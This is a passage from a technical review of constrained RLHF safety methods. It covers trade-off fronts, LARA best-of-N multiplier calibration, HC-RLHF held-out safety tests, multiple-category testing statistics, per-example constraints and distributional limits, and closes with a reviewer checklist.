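The sweep also conflicts with the rest of the study. On the same test prompts and with the same scorers, a model trained with a fixed weight of 3 has a cost of −10.60 and a reward of 0.14, better than the first three rows on both. But Du and colleagues report that the learned multiplier, with the cap of 1.495, performs significantly better than the fixed weight of 2 and than P-SACPO, Wachi and colleagues' model-merging variant. The two results are unlikely to describe the same trained model, so the sweep is weak evidence about the shape of the front.

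Another of their tests shows that a model can appear to move along the trade-off front for reasons unrelated to its threshold. Their method first trains a language model on helpfulness alone, and that model supplies the reward information for the constrained one. With the weight fixed at 3, they cut the first model's preference data to 1% of its original size. The average reward fell from 0.14 to −0.69 and the average cost from −10.60 to −12.12, which looks like the effect of a stricter threshold in a plot.

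Hounie and colleagues provide the clearest comparison of average constraints with other methods, though in supervised fine-tuning. Every model had to refuse unsafe prompts and answer safe ones, so the task had two thresholds. They measured each model's KL divergence (lower is better) from a helpful reference model on ordinary instructions, and the share of its answers to unsafe prompts that a learned cost model classed as harmless.

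| Method | KL divergence | Harmless answers, % |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | 1.9 ± 0.8 | 71 ± 9 |
| Average constraint, first threshold | 0.37 ± 0.04 | 53 ± 10 |
| Average constraint, second threshold | 5 ± 1 | 78 ± 30 |
| Constraint on every example | 0.2 ± 0.08 | 96 ± 2 |
| Relaxed constraint, stricter setting | 0.12 ± 0.01 | 77 ± 2 |
| Relaxed constraint, looser setting | 0.087 | 60 ± 1 |

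The last two rows come from a version that can violate a constraint on an example but is penalized for doing so. Lowering this penalty traces the trade-off front without changing any threshold. Constraining every example gives better safety and helpfulness than the fixed-penalty method and both average constraints. The second average constraint has a spread of 30 points, which is too large to tell whether it is safer than the first.

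In their ranking task, Hounie and colleagues also varied the threshold of the constraint on each example. A stricter threshold kept relevance at 0.73 on a standard ranking score and cut a length measure to 183, compared with 202 to 205 for three rankers trained only for relevance. A looser threshold cut the length measure to 176 and relevance to 0.72. This trade-off curve is easier to trust than those for safety, because relevance and length are clearly defined.

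### Choosing the trade-off when the model answers

A trained model has a fixed trade-off, so each new threshold usually needs more training. Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA), which Chittepu and colleagues introduced in July 2026, instead applies the trade-off when the model answers. Its best-supported form is best-of-N sampling with a composite score. The unchanged model writes N answers to each request, and a program returns the one with the highest r − λc.

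To find λ, Chittepu and colleagues drew 20 answers to each of 2,000 prompts, scored them for reward and cost, and minimised the dual function. A new cap requires only a repeat of this one-dimensional search. They tried a range of caps on Llama-3.2-3B with N = 20:

| Cap on average cost | Multiplier | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −2.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
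| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | infeasible | |

Each multiplier gives the rate at which the objective falls as the cap tightens. The model's average cost is already −3.50 without a penalty, so the first two caps are slack. Tightening the cap from −4.00 to −4.25 lowers the ideal policy's objective by 0.15 to 0.42 points, which are the multipliers at the two caps times 0.25. The next step of the same size could lower it by up to 4.3 points. Few developers would want a cap of −4.50 for this model, and they can learn this from the sweep without any training.

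In most of the binding rows the average cost is about 0.13 below the cap, although in theory it should equal the cap. The sample of 20 answers per prompt may be too small, since Huang and colleagues got multipliers that were too high with fewer than about 100. Best-of-N also differs from the ideal policy. Suppose the three-answer model draws four answers and returns the one with the highest score. Average harm is then 0.80 for any λ below 1, 0.19 for any λ between 1 and 2, and 0.01 above 2. The ideal multiplier of 2.88 would give an average harm of 0.01 instead of 0.10. With many prompts these steps smooth out, but some mismatch can remain.

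Chittepu and colleagues also prove a bound on the error of the estimated multiplier, but it is too loose to be useful. With 20 answers per prompt, rewards and costs between −1 and 1, λ at most 1 and β equal to 1, one term of the bound allows an error of about 345 in the average cost. The sweep is better evidence that the calibration works.

They then compared methods on 1,024 test prompts, using the evaluation models from Safe RLHF to score reward and cost. With the calibrated multiplier of 0.6, best-of-N had the best trade-off of the methods that leave the model unchanged. Its answers were more helpful than those of SafeDPO, a trained baseline, and about as harmless. Without a penalty, the answers were very harmful, while a multiplier of 2 reduced helpfulness for little extra safety. Safe RLHF did better than all of these.

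LARA therefore reduces the need for training but doesn't yet replace it. It also has to generate and score N answers for each request. Chittepu and colleagues tested variants that need less computation and adjust the model's output word by word, but these made Llama less helpful than it was before any alignment. Their experiments use a single cost constraint, so they don't measure how much helpfulness is lost when several constraints compete.

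### Sweeping several thresholds at once

The number of runs grows quickly with the number of costs. Five thresholds for each of three costs make 125 combinations, and three random seeds for each combination make 375 training runs. Many of these runs would be wasted, either because some thresholds are too loose to constrain the policy or because no policy can meet all three at once.

The developer can start with the least compute by calculating the multipliers for all 125 combinations from stored answers. LARA's sample has 40,000 answers, so scoring a sample of that size for one reward and three costs takes 160,000 scores. The developer can then drop the slack and infeasible combinations and plot the predicted front, though its accuracy is limited by the quality of the stored sample. The last step is to train a handful of models in the region of interest.

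If even that is too much, the developer can train one model at the preferred thresholds and then vary one threshold at a time. With three costs and four other values for each, this takes 13 runs. It misses combinations in which two caps loosen together. The multipliers from the first run help the developer choose which caps to vary. A cap with a large multiplier is worth varying, while a slack cap is not unless the developer plans to tighten it.

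Runs can also be shorter if each starts from a neighbouring model on the front that has already been trained. Du and colleagues' runs took less than an hour each, but their uneven sweep suggests that 20 steps are too few.

Wachi and colleagues avoid new training by merging models, averaging the parameters of two finished models. They take one model aligned only for helpfulness and one aligned for safety with a deliberately large multiplier, and give the second a weight q of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. A related operation on answer probabilities is exact for ideal policies. Raising the first model's probabilities to the power 1 − q and the second's to the power q, multiplying them and rescaling the result gives the optimal policy for q times the large multiplier. In the running example, combining the unconstrained policy with the policy for λ = 5.76 this way at q = 0.5 gives probabilities of 0.100,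 0.658 and 0.242, the solution for λ = 2.88.

Averaging parameters only approximates this, but the merged models beat a plain average of a helpfulness-only model and a safety-only model. Wachi and colleagues tried merging with one cost. With three costs, the same idea needs one helpfulness model and three safety models, and mixing them can cover many combinations of multipliers. Merging sweeps over weights, so the developer still has to measure the costs of each merged model and keep those that meet the caps.

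### Reading a published front

Whether a trade-off front appears can depend on the judge. When GPT-4o-mini rated LARA's answers, the scores barely changed between multipliers of 0, 0.6 and 2. Chittepu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between GPT-4o-mini's helpfulness and harmlessness ratings, compared with 0.13 for the learned scorers. They conclude that the judge conflates the two qualities and recommend measuring the trade-off with the learned scorers. Du and colleagues also found no distinct front in GPT-4's ratings, and suspect that GPT-4 counts safety as helpfulness on sensitive prompts.

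The explanation is plausible, but learned scorers have the opposite problem. They are often trained on data similar to the data behind the reward and cost models, so a method can score well by exploiting errors they share. Flat scores from an outside judge might also mean that readers wouldn't notice the difference. Using separate prompts for safety and helpfulness, as in Wachi and colleagues' study, removes part of the confusion, and human ratings on both sets would be better still. A trade-off front that appears under both learned scorers and outside judges is more trustworthy than one that appears under only one of them.

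Each point should also come with its thresholds and the measured value of every cost, including costs that aren't on the plot. In the running example, adding the refusal cap raised average reward without changing average harm. On a plot of reward against harm, the model with only a harm cap would therefore look poorly trained, although it is the optimum for its own problem.

Finally, building a front from the best of many runs makes the method look better than it is. If ten equally good runs differ only by chance, the best one scores about 1.5 standard deviations above their average. A method with ten runs will therefore beat an equally good method with one run most of the time. A fair comparison uses the same number of settings for each method, chooses the best ones on separate prompts, and repeats the chosen settings with several seeds. When researchers report the spread of their results,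 as Hounie and colleagues do, readers can check whether two points differ by more than chance.

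## Checking that each constraint holds

Plotting a point on a trade-off front assumes that the model meets its thresholds. The training log is weak evidence for this, because "the constraint holds" can mean three different things, each needing its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The learned cost averages below its threshold on the training prompts | Fresh answers from the final model to a sample of those prompts, scored by the cost model |
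| The learned cost averages below its threshold on new prompts | Answers to prompts that played no part in training or in choosing the model, with an allowance for sampling error |
| The behaviour is acceptable | People's labels, or a judge that people have checked, counted as failure rates on named kinds of prompt |

Checking a constraint even on the training prompts requires sampling new answers from the final policy, because the logged average is usually a moving average over several earlier policies. A model can also meet a threshold on its training prompts but miss it on others. Cost models misjudge some answers, so a low average cost on new prompts doesn't prove that people would find the answers safe.

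### A safety test on held-out prompts

A binding constraint puts the average cost exactly at its cap, which makes the model hard to certify. Suppose the three-answer model has average harm of 0.10, equal to its cap, and a developer measures harm on 4,000 new prompts. A test at the 5% level adds a margin for sampling error to the measured average and passes the model only if the total is within the cap, so a model exactly at the cap passes 5% of the time.

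To have a 90% chance of passing, the model needs a true average harm of about 0.087. Training to that target raises the multiplier from 2.88 to 3.04 and lowers the average reward from 1.86 to 1.84. With only 400 test prompts, the target drops to 0.064 and the reward to 1.81, so using a small test set reduces helpfulness.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* turns this idea into a training method, HC-RLHF, published in June 2025. It works as follows:

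1. Split the prompts into a training set and a smaller test set.
2. Train a candidate model under a pessimistic constraint, which requires the average cost plus K times the standard deviation of the cost to stay within the threshold.
3. Have the candidate answer the n test prompts, score the answers with the cost model, and compute an upper bound on the true average cost.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is within the threshold. Otherwise return no model, in which case the developer can keep the old one.

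The upper bound comes from Student's t-test:

U = average cost + t·s/√n

Here s is the standard deviation of the measured costs, and t depends on δ, the risk of error the developer accepts. The experiments used δ = 0.1 and 4,000 test prompts, so t is about 1.28. If s is 5, the margin is 0.10. The printed algorithm compares U with 0, so a developer with a different threshold must first subtract that threshold from the costs.

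Training uses a much larger margin than the test, because the policy keeps adapting to the training prompts and its measured cost on them underestimates its true cost. Here K = 4t/√B + 2t/√n, where B is the batch size and each t is set by its own sample size. For a batch of 128 answers, K is about 0.50. With s = 5, training therefore keeps the average about 2.5 points below the threshold, roughly 25 times the margin in the test. Most of the extra safety probably comes from this stricter target, and a developer could also set it by hand in Safe RLHF.

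The standard deviation in the constraint also changes which answers training favours. If c̄ is the average cost, the penalty on an answer with cost c is, apart from a constant,

λ·(c + K(c − c̄)²/(2s))

This penalty falls as c falls until c is s/K below the average, which is two standard deviations when K is 0.5. Below that point, safer answers get larger penalties, so the policy has less to gain from offsetting unsafe answers with extremely safe ones.

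### What the guarantee covers

The theorem shows that HC-RLHF has at most a δ probability of returning a model whose true average cost exceeds the threshold. This holds however badly training went, because the proof relies only on the test.

This doesn't guarantee that at least 90% of the returned models are safe. Suppose nine out of ten candidates are just over the threshold and pass 10% of the time, while the remaining one is safe and passes 90% of the time. Then 9% of all candidates are unsafe and pass, and 9% are safe and pass, so half of the returned models are unsafe. Repeated attempts add to the risk. A developer who trains and tests five unsafe candidates on separate test sets, each with δ = 0.1, has up to a 41% chance of releasing one of them. Dividing δ by the number of planned attempts keeps this chance at or below 10%.

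The t-test assumes that the average measured cost is normally distributed. This is usually reasonable with thousands of prompts, but less so when a few extreme costs dominate the average. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't need this assumption, but it requires costs to lie within a fixed range. For costs between −20 and 20, its margin on 4,000 prompts is 0.68, compared with 0.10 for the t-test.

The guarantee also assumes that the test set contains the same mix of prompts that users send. In their work on LARA, Chittepu and colleagues similarly warn that a multiplier computed on one set of prompts may not suit the prompts that users send.

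The most important limit is that the guarantee applies only to the cost model's scores. The HC-RLHF team trained its cost model on pairwise comparisons alone, without the safe-or-unsafe labels that Dai and colleagues used to fix the zero point. The zero is therefore arbitrary, and an average cost below 0 does not by itself show that the answers are safe. However, the proof works for any score, so a developer can run the same test on human labels, with 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for a safe one. The guarantee then covers the rate of answers that people judge unsafe.

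### Results of HC-RLHF

The team checked the guarantee directly on Qwen2-1.5B, the smallest of three models. They ran the method 30 times on resampled training sets of 1,000 prompts, with a threshold of 0, and measured each resulting model on a large held-out set. No run returned an unsafe model. If the runs were independent, the failure rate is below 9.5% with 95% confidence, just under the guaranteed limit of 10%. But every candidate passed the test, so the experiment did not show that the test can reject an unsafe model.

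A second experiment used Llama-3.2-3B with 72,000 training prompts and tested five thresholds from 0 to −12. HC-RLHF met all five. Safe RLHF met 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12. There was one run per threshold, and the larger training margin alone could explain the difference.

GPT-4o-mini also compared the two Llama models' answers to 100 new prompts. HC-RLHF won 55 comparisons and lost 30 on helpfulness, and won 46 and lost 29 on harmlessness. A harmlessness gap at least that large would occur by chance about 6% of the time, so that result is only suggestive.

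All of these experiments used a single cost model. The team broke down one comparison by category, but its 83 prompts covered eight categories, or about ten prompts each. Ten answers without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 26%, at 95% confidence.

### Testing 14 constraints together

With several constraints, the right test depends on what the developer wants to claim. Suppose a release requires a model to pass a separate test at the 5% level for each of 14 harm categories. An unsafe model is over the limit in at least one category, and it passes that category's test at most 5% of the time. Requiring it to pass the other 13 tests as well can't raise its chance of release, so that chance is at most 5% without any correction for the number of tests.

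A safe model can fail a test by chance. If a model is safe in all 14 categories and has an independent 90% chance of passing each test, it has only a 23% chance of passing all of them. To raise that to 90%, it needs a 99.25% chance of passing each test, which takes nearly twice as many prompts per category.

A developer who publishes a list of the categories that passed makes a separate claim about each one. If all 14 categories were exactly at their limits and the tests were independent, each at the 5% level, at least one would pass by luck 51% of the time. Testing each category at 0.05/14 = 0.0036 instead keeps the chance of any false claim at or below 5%, even if the tests are not independent.

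| Goal | Level of each test | Safe model's chance of passing each test | Prompts per category, relative to a single test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test one category | 0.05 | 90% | 1 |
| Release only if all 14 pass | 0.05 | 99.25% | 1.9 |
| Make a claim about each category | 0.0036 | 90% | 1.8 |
| Make a claim about each, with all 14 likely to pass | 0.0036 | 99.25% | 3.1 |

These ratios apply to tests of averages over many prompts. Rates of rare failures need a direct count.

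### How many prompts a low failure rate needs

To certify a violation rate below 1% with 95% confidence, a developer needs 299 prompts with no failures. A model that fails 1% of the time passes n prompts in a row with probability 0.99ⁿ, and 299 is the smallest n that makes this less than 0.05. At the corrected level of 0.0036, the developer needs 561 prompts with no failures.

Requiring zero failures can reject a good model. The table shows alternatives that give the same 95% confidence, and how often a model with a true failure rate of 0.1% in every category would pass.

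| Failures allowed | Prompts per category | Passes one category | Passes all 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 30% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% | 69% |
| 3 | 773 | 99% | 89% |

With 299 prompts per category, a model whose failure rate is a tenth of the limit would almost always fail in at least one category. Testing 773 prompts per category and allowing three failures in each makes that model likely to be released, but people then have to label 10,822 answers.

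An automatic judge can reduce that work if people check every answer it flags and measure how many failures it misses. If it catches 85% of failures, a true rate of 1% shows up as 0.85%, and certification takes 351 prompts without a confirmed failure instead of 299. These need to be different prompts, because answers to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. Ten answers to each of 30 prompts therefore provide less evidence than one answer to each of 300 prompts.

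### Limits on single prompts

A model can meet a cap on average cost and still occasionally give terrible answers. If 99 answers out of 100 have a cost of −3 and one has a cost of 20, the average is −2.77, which satisfies a cap of −2. The average over the worst 5% of answers, called the conditional value at risk (CVaR), is 1.6. A developer can compute it from the same scores and report it too.

Hounie and colleagues measured constraint violations on test examples for their supervised fine-tuning tasks. They reported how far the worst 5% of examples were over their limits, using a different scale for each task.

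| Method | Tool calling | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | 16 ± 5 | 0.32 ± 0.03 |
| Average constraint | 18 ± 2 | 0.31 ± 0.04 |
| Constraint on every example | 9.4 ± 0.8 | 0.09 ± 0.002 |

Their method gives each training example its own multiplier. Write vᵢ for the amount by which example i exceeds its limit, which is negative if the model is within the limit. The loss includes a squared penalty with strength α, and training then presses on example i with a weight of

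max(0, λᵢ + 2αvᵢ)

With α = 1 and λᵢ = 0.5, an example 0.3 over its limit gets a weight of 1.1, and one 0.4 inside its limit gets a weight of 0. At each step, the program computes vᵢ for the examples in the batch, updates their multipliers, and then updates the model. Hard examples build up large multipliers, while easy ones end up with zero weight. The method stores one extra number per example and adds no measurable time.

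Some examples may have wrong labels or limits that the model can't meet, and their multipliers would grow forever. Hounie and colleagues therefore let the optimization loosen the limit on example i by an amount uᵢ, with a penalty of βuᵢ². (This β is separate from the KL weight.) The limit loosens until the marginal penalty, 2βuᵢ, equals the multiplier λᵢ, so uᵢ = λᵢ/(2β). If the model can't get closer than 0.5 to an example's limit, that example's multiplier ends at β. The developer chooses only β, and the optimization determines which limits to loosen.

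For the safety task, the team kept only the examples on which more than two annotators all agreed, and sampled 4,200 from each of three harm categories (violence, financial and property crime, and privacy). The win rate in the table is the share of ordinary instructions on which GPT-5.1 preferred the trained model to the starting model, adjusted for length.

| Method | Refuses harmful prompts | Harmless answers | Win rate |
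|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0% | 29.9% | 50.0% |
| Average constraint, medium | 70.0% | 88.0% | 44.2% |
| Average constraint, strict | 100.0% | 96.4% | 41.2% |
| Constraint on every example | 99.8% | 96.6% | 45.0% |
| Relaxed, β = 20 | 73.0% | 76.6% | 46.8% |
| Relaxed, β = 5 | 21.0% | 45.8% | 49.9% |

Here the strict average constraint is as safe as the constraint on every example, and the gain is about four points of win rate. In the smaller comparison discussed with the trade-off fronts, the same average constraint produced only 78% harmless answers, with a spread of 30 points. Together, these results suggest that safety under average constraints varies a lot from run to run, and that the safety advantage of limits on each example is less certain than either table implies.

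In the relaxed rows, loosening affects more than a few odd examples. With β = 5, the model refuses only about a fifth of the harmful prompts. The refusal count is crude because it includes any answer that opens with a phrase such as "I'm sorry", even if the model then complies.

In the tool-calling task described earlier, the caps on the three wrong behaviours were equal, and each training example included only one of these behaviours, picked at random. The scores below are F1 scores for Llama-3.2-1B. F1 combines the share of a behaviour's cases the model finds with how often it is right when it chooses that behaviour.

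| Method | Call a tool | Ask a follow-up question | Report that no tool fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average constraints | 77.1 ± 2.6 | 60.2 ± 12.1 | 87.1 ± 1.0 |
| Constraints on every example | 79.3 ± 0.4 | 77.2 ± 0.3 | 79.1 ± 0.4 |

Limits on every example raised the weakest score by 17 points and lowered the strongest by 8. Both methods cut the share of answers that ignored the tools altogether from 52.3% to 0.5% or less. Contrastive preference optimization, an existing preference method with a fixed penalty, averaged slightly higher over the three scores (80.1 against 78.5) but did worse on follow-up questions. On a second model, xLAM-2-1b, limits on every example raised the score on follow-up questions by 5 points and barely lowered the other scores.

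Meeting a limit on every training example doesn't ensure that the model meets it on new ones. When Hounie and colleagues first trained on a 30,000-example PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, the constraints changed the model's behaviour on the training examples, but results on test examples were almost the same with and without the constraints. They then switched to the more carefully filtered data. In another experiment, the method ranked 5% more training pairs correctly than a rival method, but the same number of test pairs.

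The method would also be harder to apply in RLHF. In supervised training, the program can compute the probability of a fixed refusal exactly, but with a cost model it would have to estimate each prompt's average cost from one or two sampled answers. In a ten-epoch run, it would update each multiplier only ten times. Setting limits on groups of prompts is a compromise, since each group supplies many answers.

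### Limits on the whole distribution

Another approach compares the full distribution of the new policy's costs with the reference policy's. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) bases its method, RAD, on first-order stochastic dominance. This condition requires that, when both sets of costs are sorted from lowest to highest, the new policy's cost is no higher than the reference policy's at any position. For example, the new policy's worst 1% of costs must be no worse than the reference policy's worst 1%.

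That condition is hard to train on, so RAD uses a substitute. At each position it takes the reduction in cost, counts any increase as zero, and requires the average of these reductions to be at least κ. Suppose four equally likely answers cost −1, 0, 1 and 2 under the reference policy, and −5, −4, −3 and 6 under the new one. The reductions are 4, 4, 4 and 0, which average 3, even though the highest cost has risen from 2 to 6.

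Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that satisfying the substitute doesn't guarantee dominance. It is easier to satisfy than a requirement that the average cost drop by κ, because it ignores cost increases. In the example, the average cost fell by only 2. A reviewer should therefore also compute the opposite quantity, which counts only the increases. It should be close to zero, but in the example it is 1.

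RAD can also weight some positions more than others, and putting the weight on the highest costs makes it sensitive to CVaR and similar measures of bad outcomes. Chittepu and colleagues report that RAD's answers were competitive in helpfulness with Safe RLHF's and less harmful, including on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests unlike the training data. The method uses one cost model, so a developer with 14 categories would need to extend it. Estimates of the worst 1% also need many answers in each category.

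### A checklist for a reviewer

1. Confirm that the results come from the exact model and sampling settings planned for release, not from an earlier checkpoint.
2. Ask who has used the test prompts, and for what. If the team used them to choose a checkpoint, a threshold or a multiplier, ask for new ones.
3. Count the models that the team tested before this one, including the failures, and check that the error level allows for them.
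4. For each constraint, ask for the threshold and the date when the team fixed it, the measured average, the upper bound and the number of prompts. Recompute one bound from the raw scores.
5. Ask what a cost of zero means. If the answer relies only on comparisons between answers, ask for a labelled failure rate.
6. Check whether the release rule requires every category to pass or the report makes claims about single categories, and apply the matching error level.
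7. Treat "no failures" in a category as a bound that depends on the number of prompts. With 50 prompts, the rate could still be almost 6%.
8. Read the answers with the highest costs, and have people label a random sample of those that the cost model scored as safe. The second group shows what the cost model misses.
9. Test refusals on ordinary requests with the same care as harm on hostile ones, because a model can pass every harm test by refusing.
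10. Compare the test prompts with recent real use, and set a date for repeating the test.
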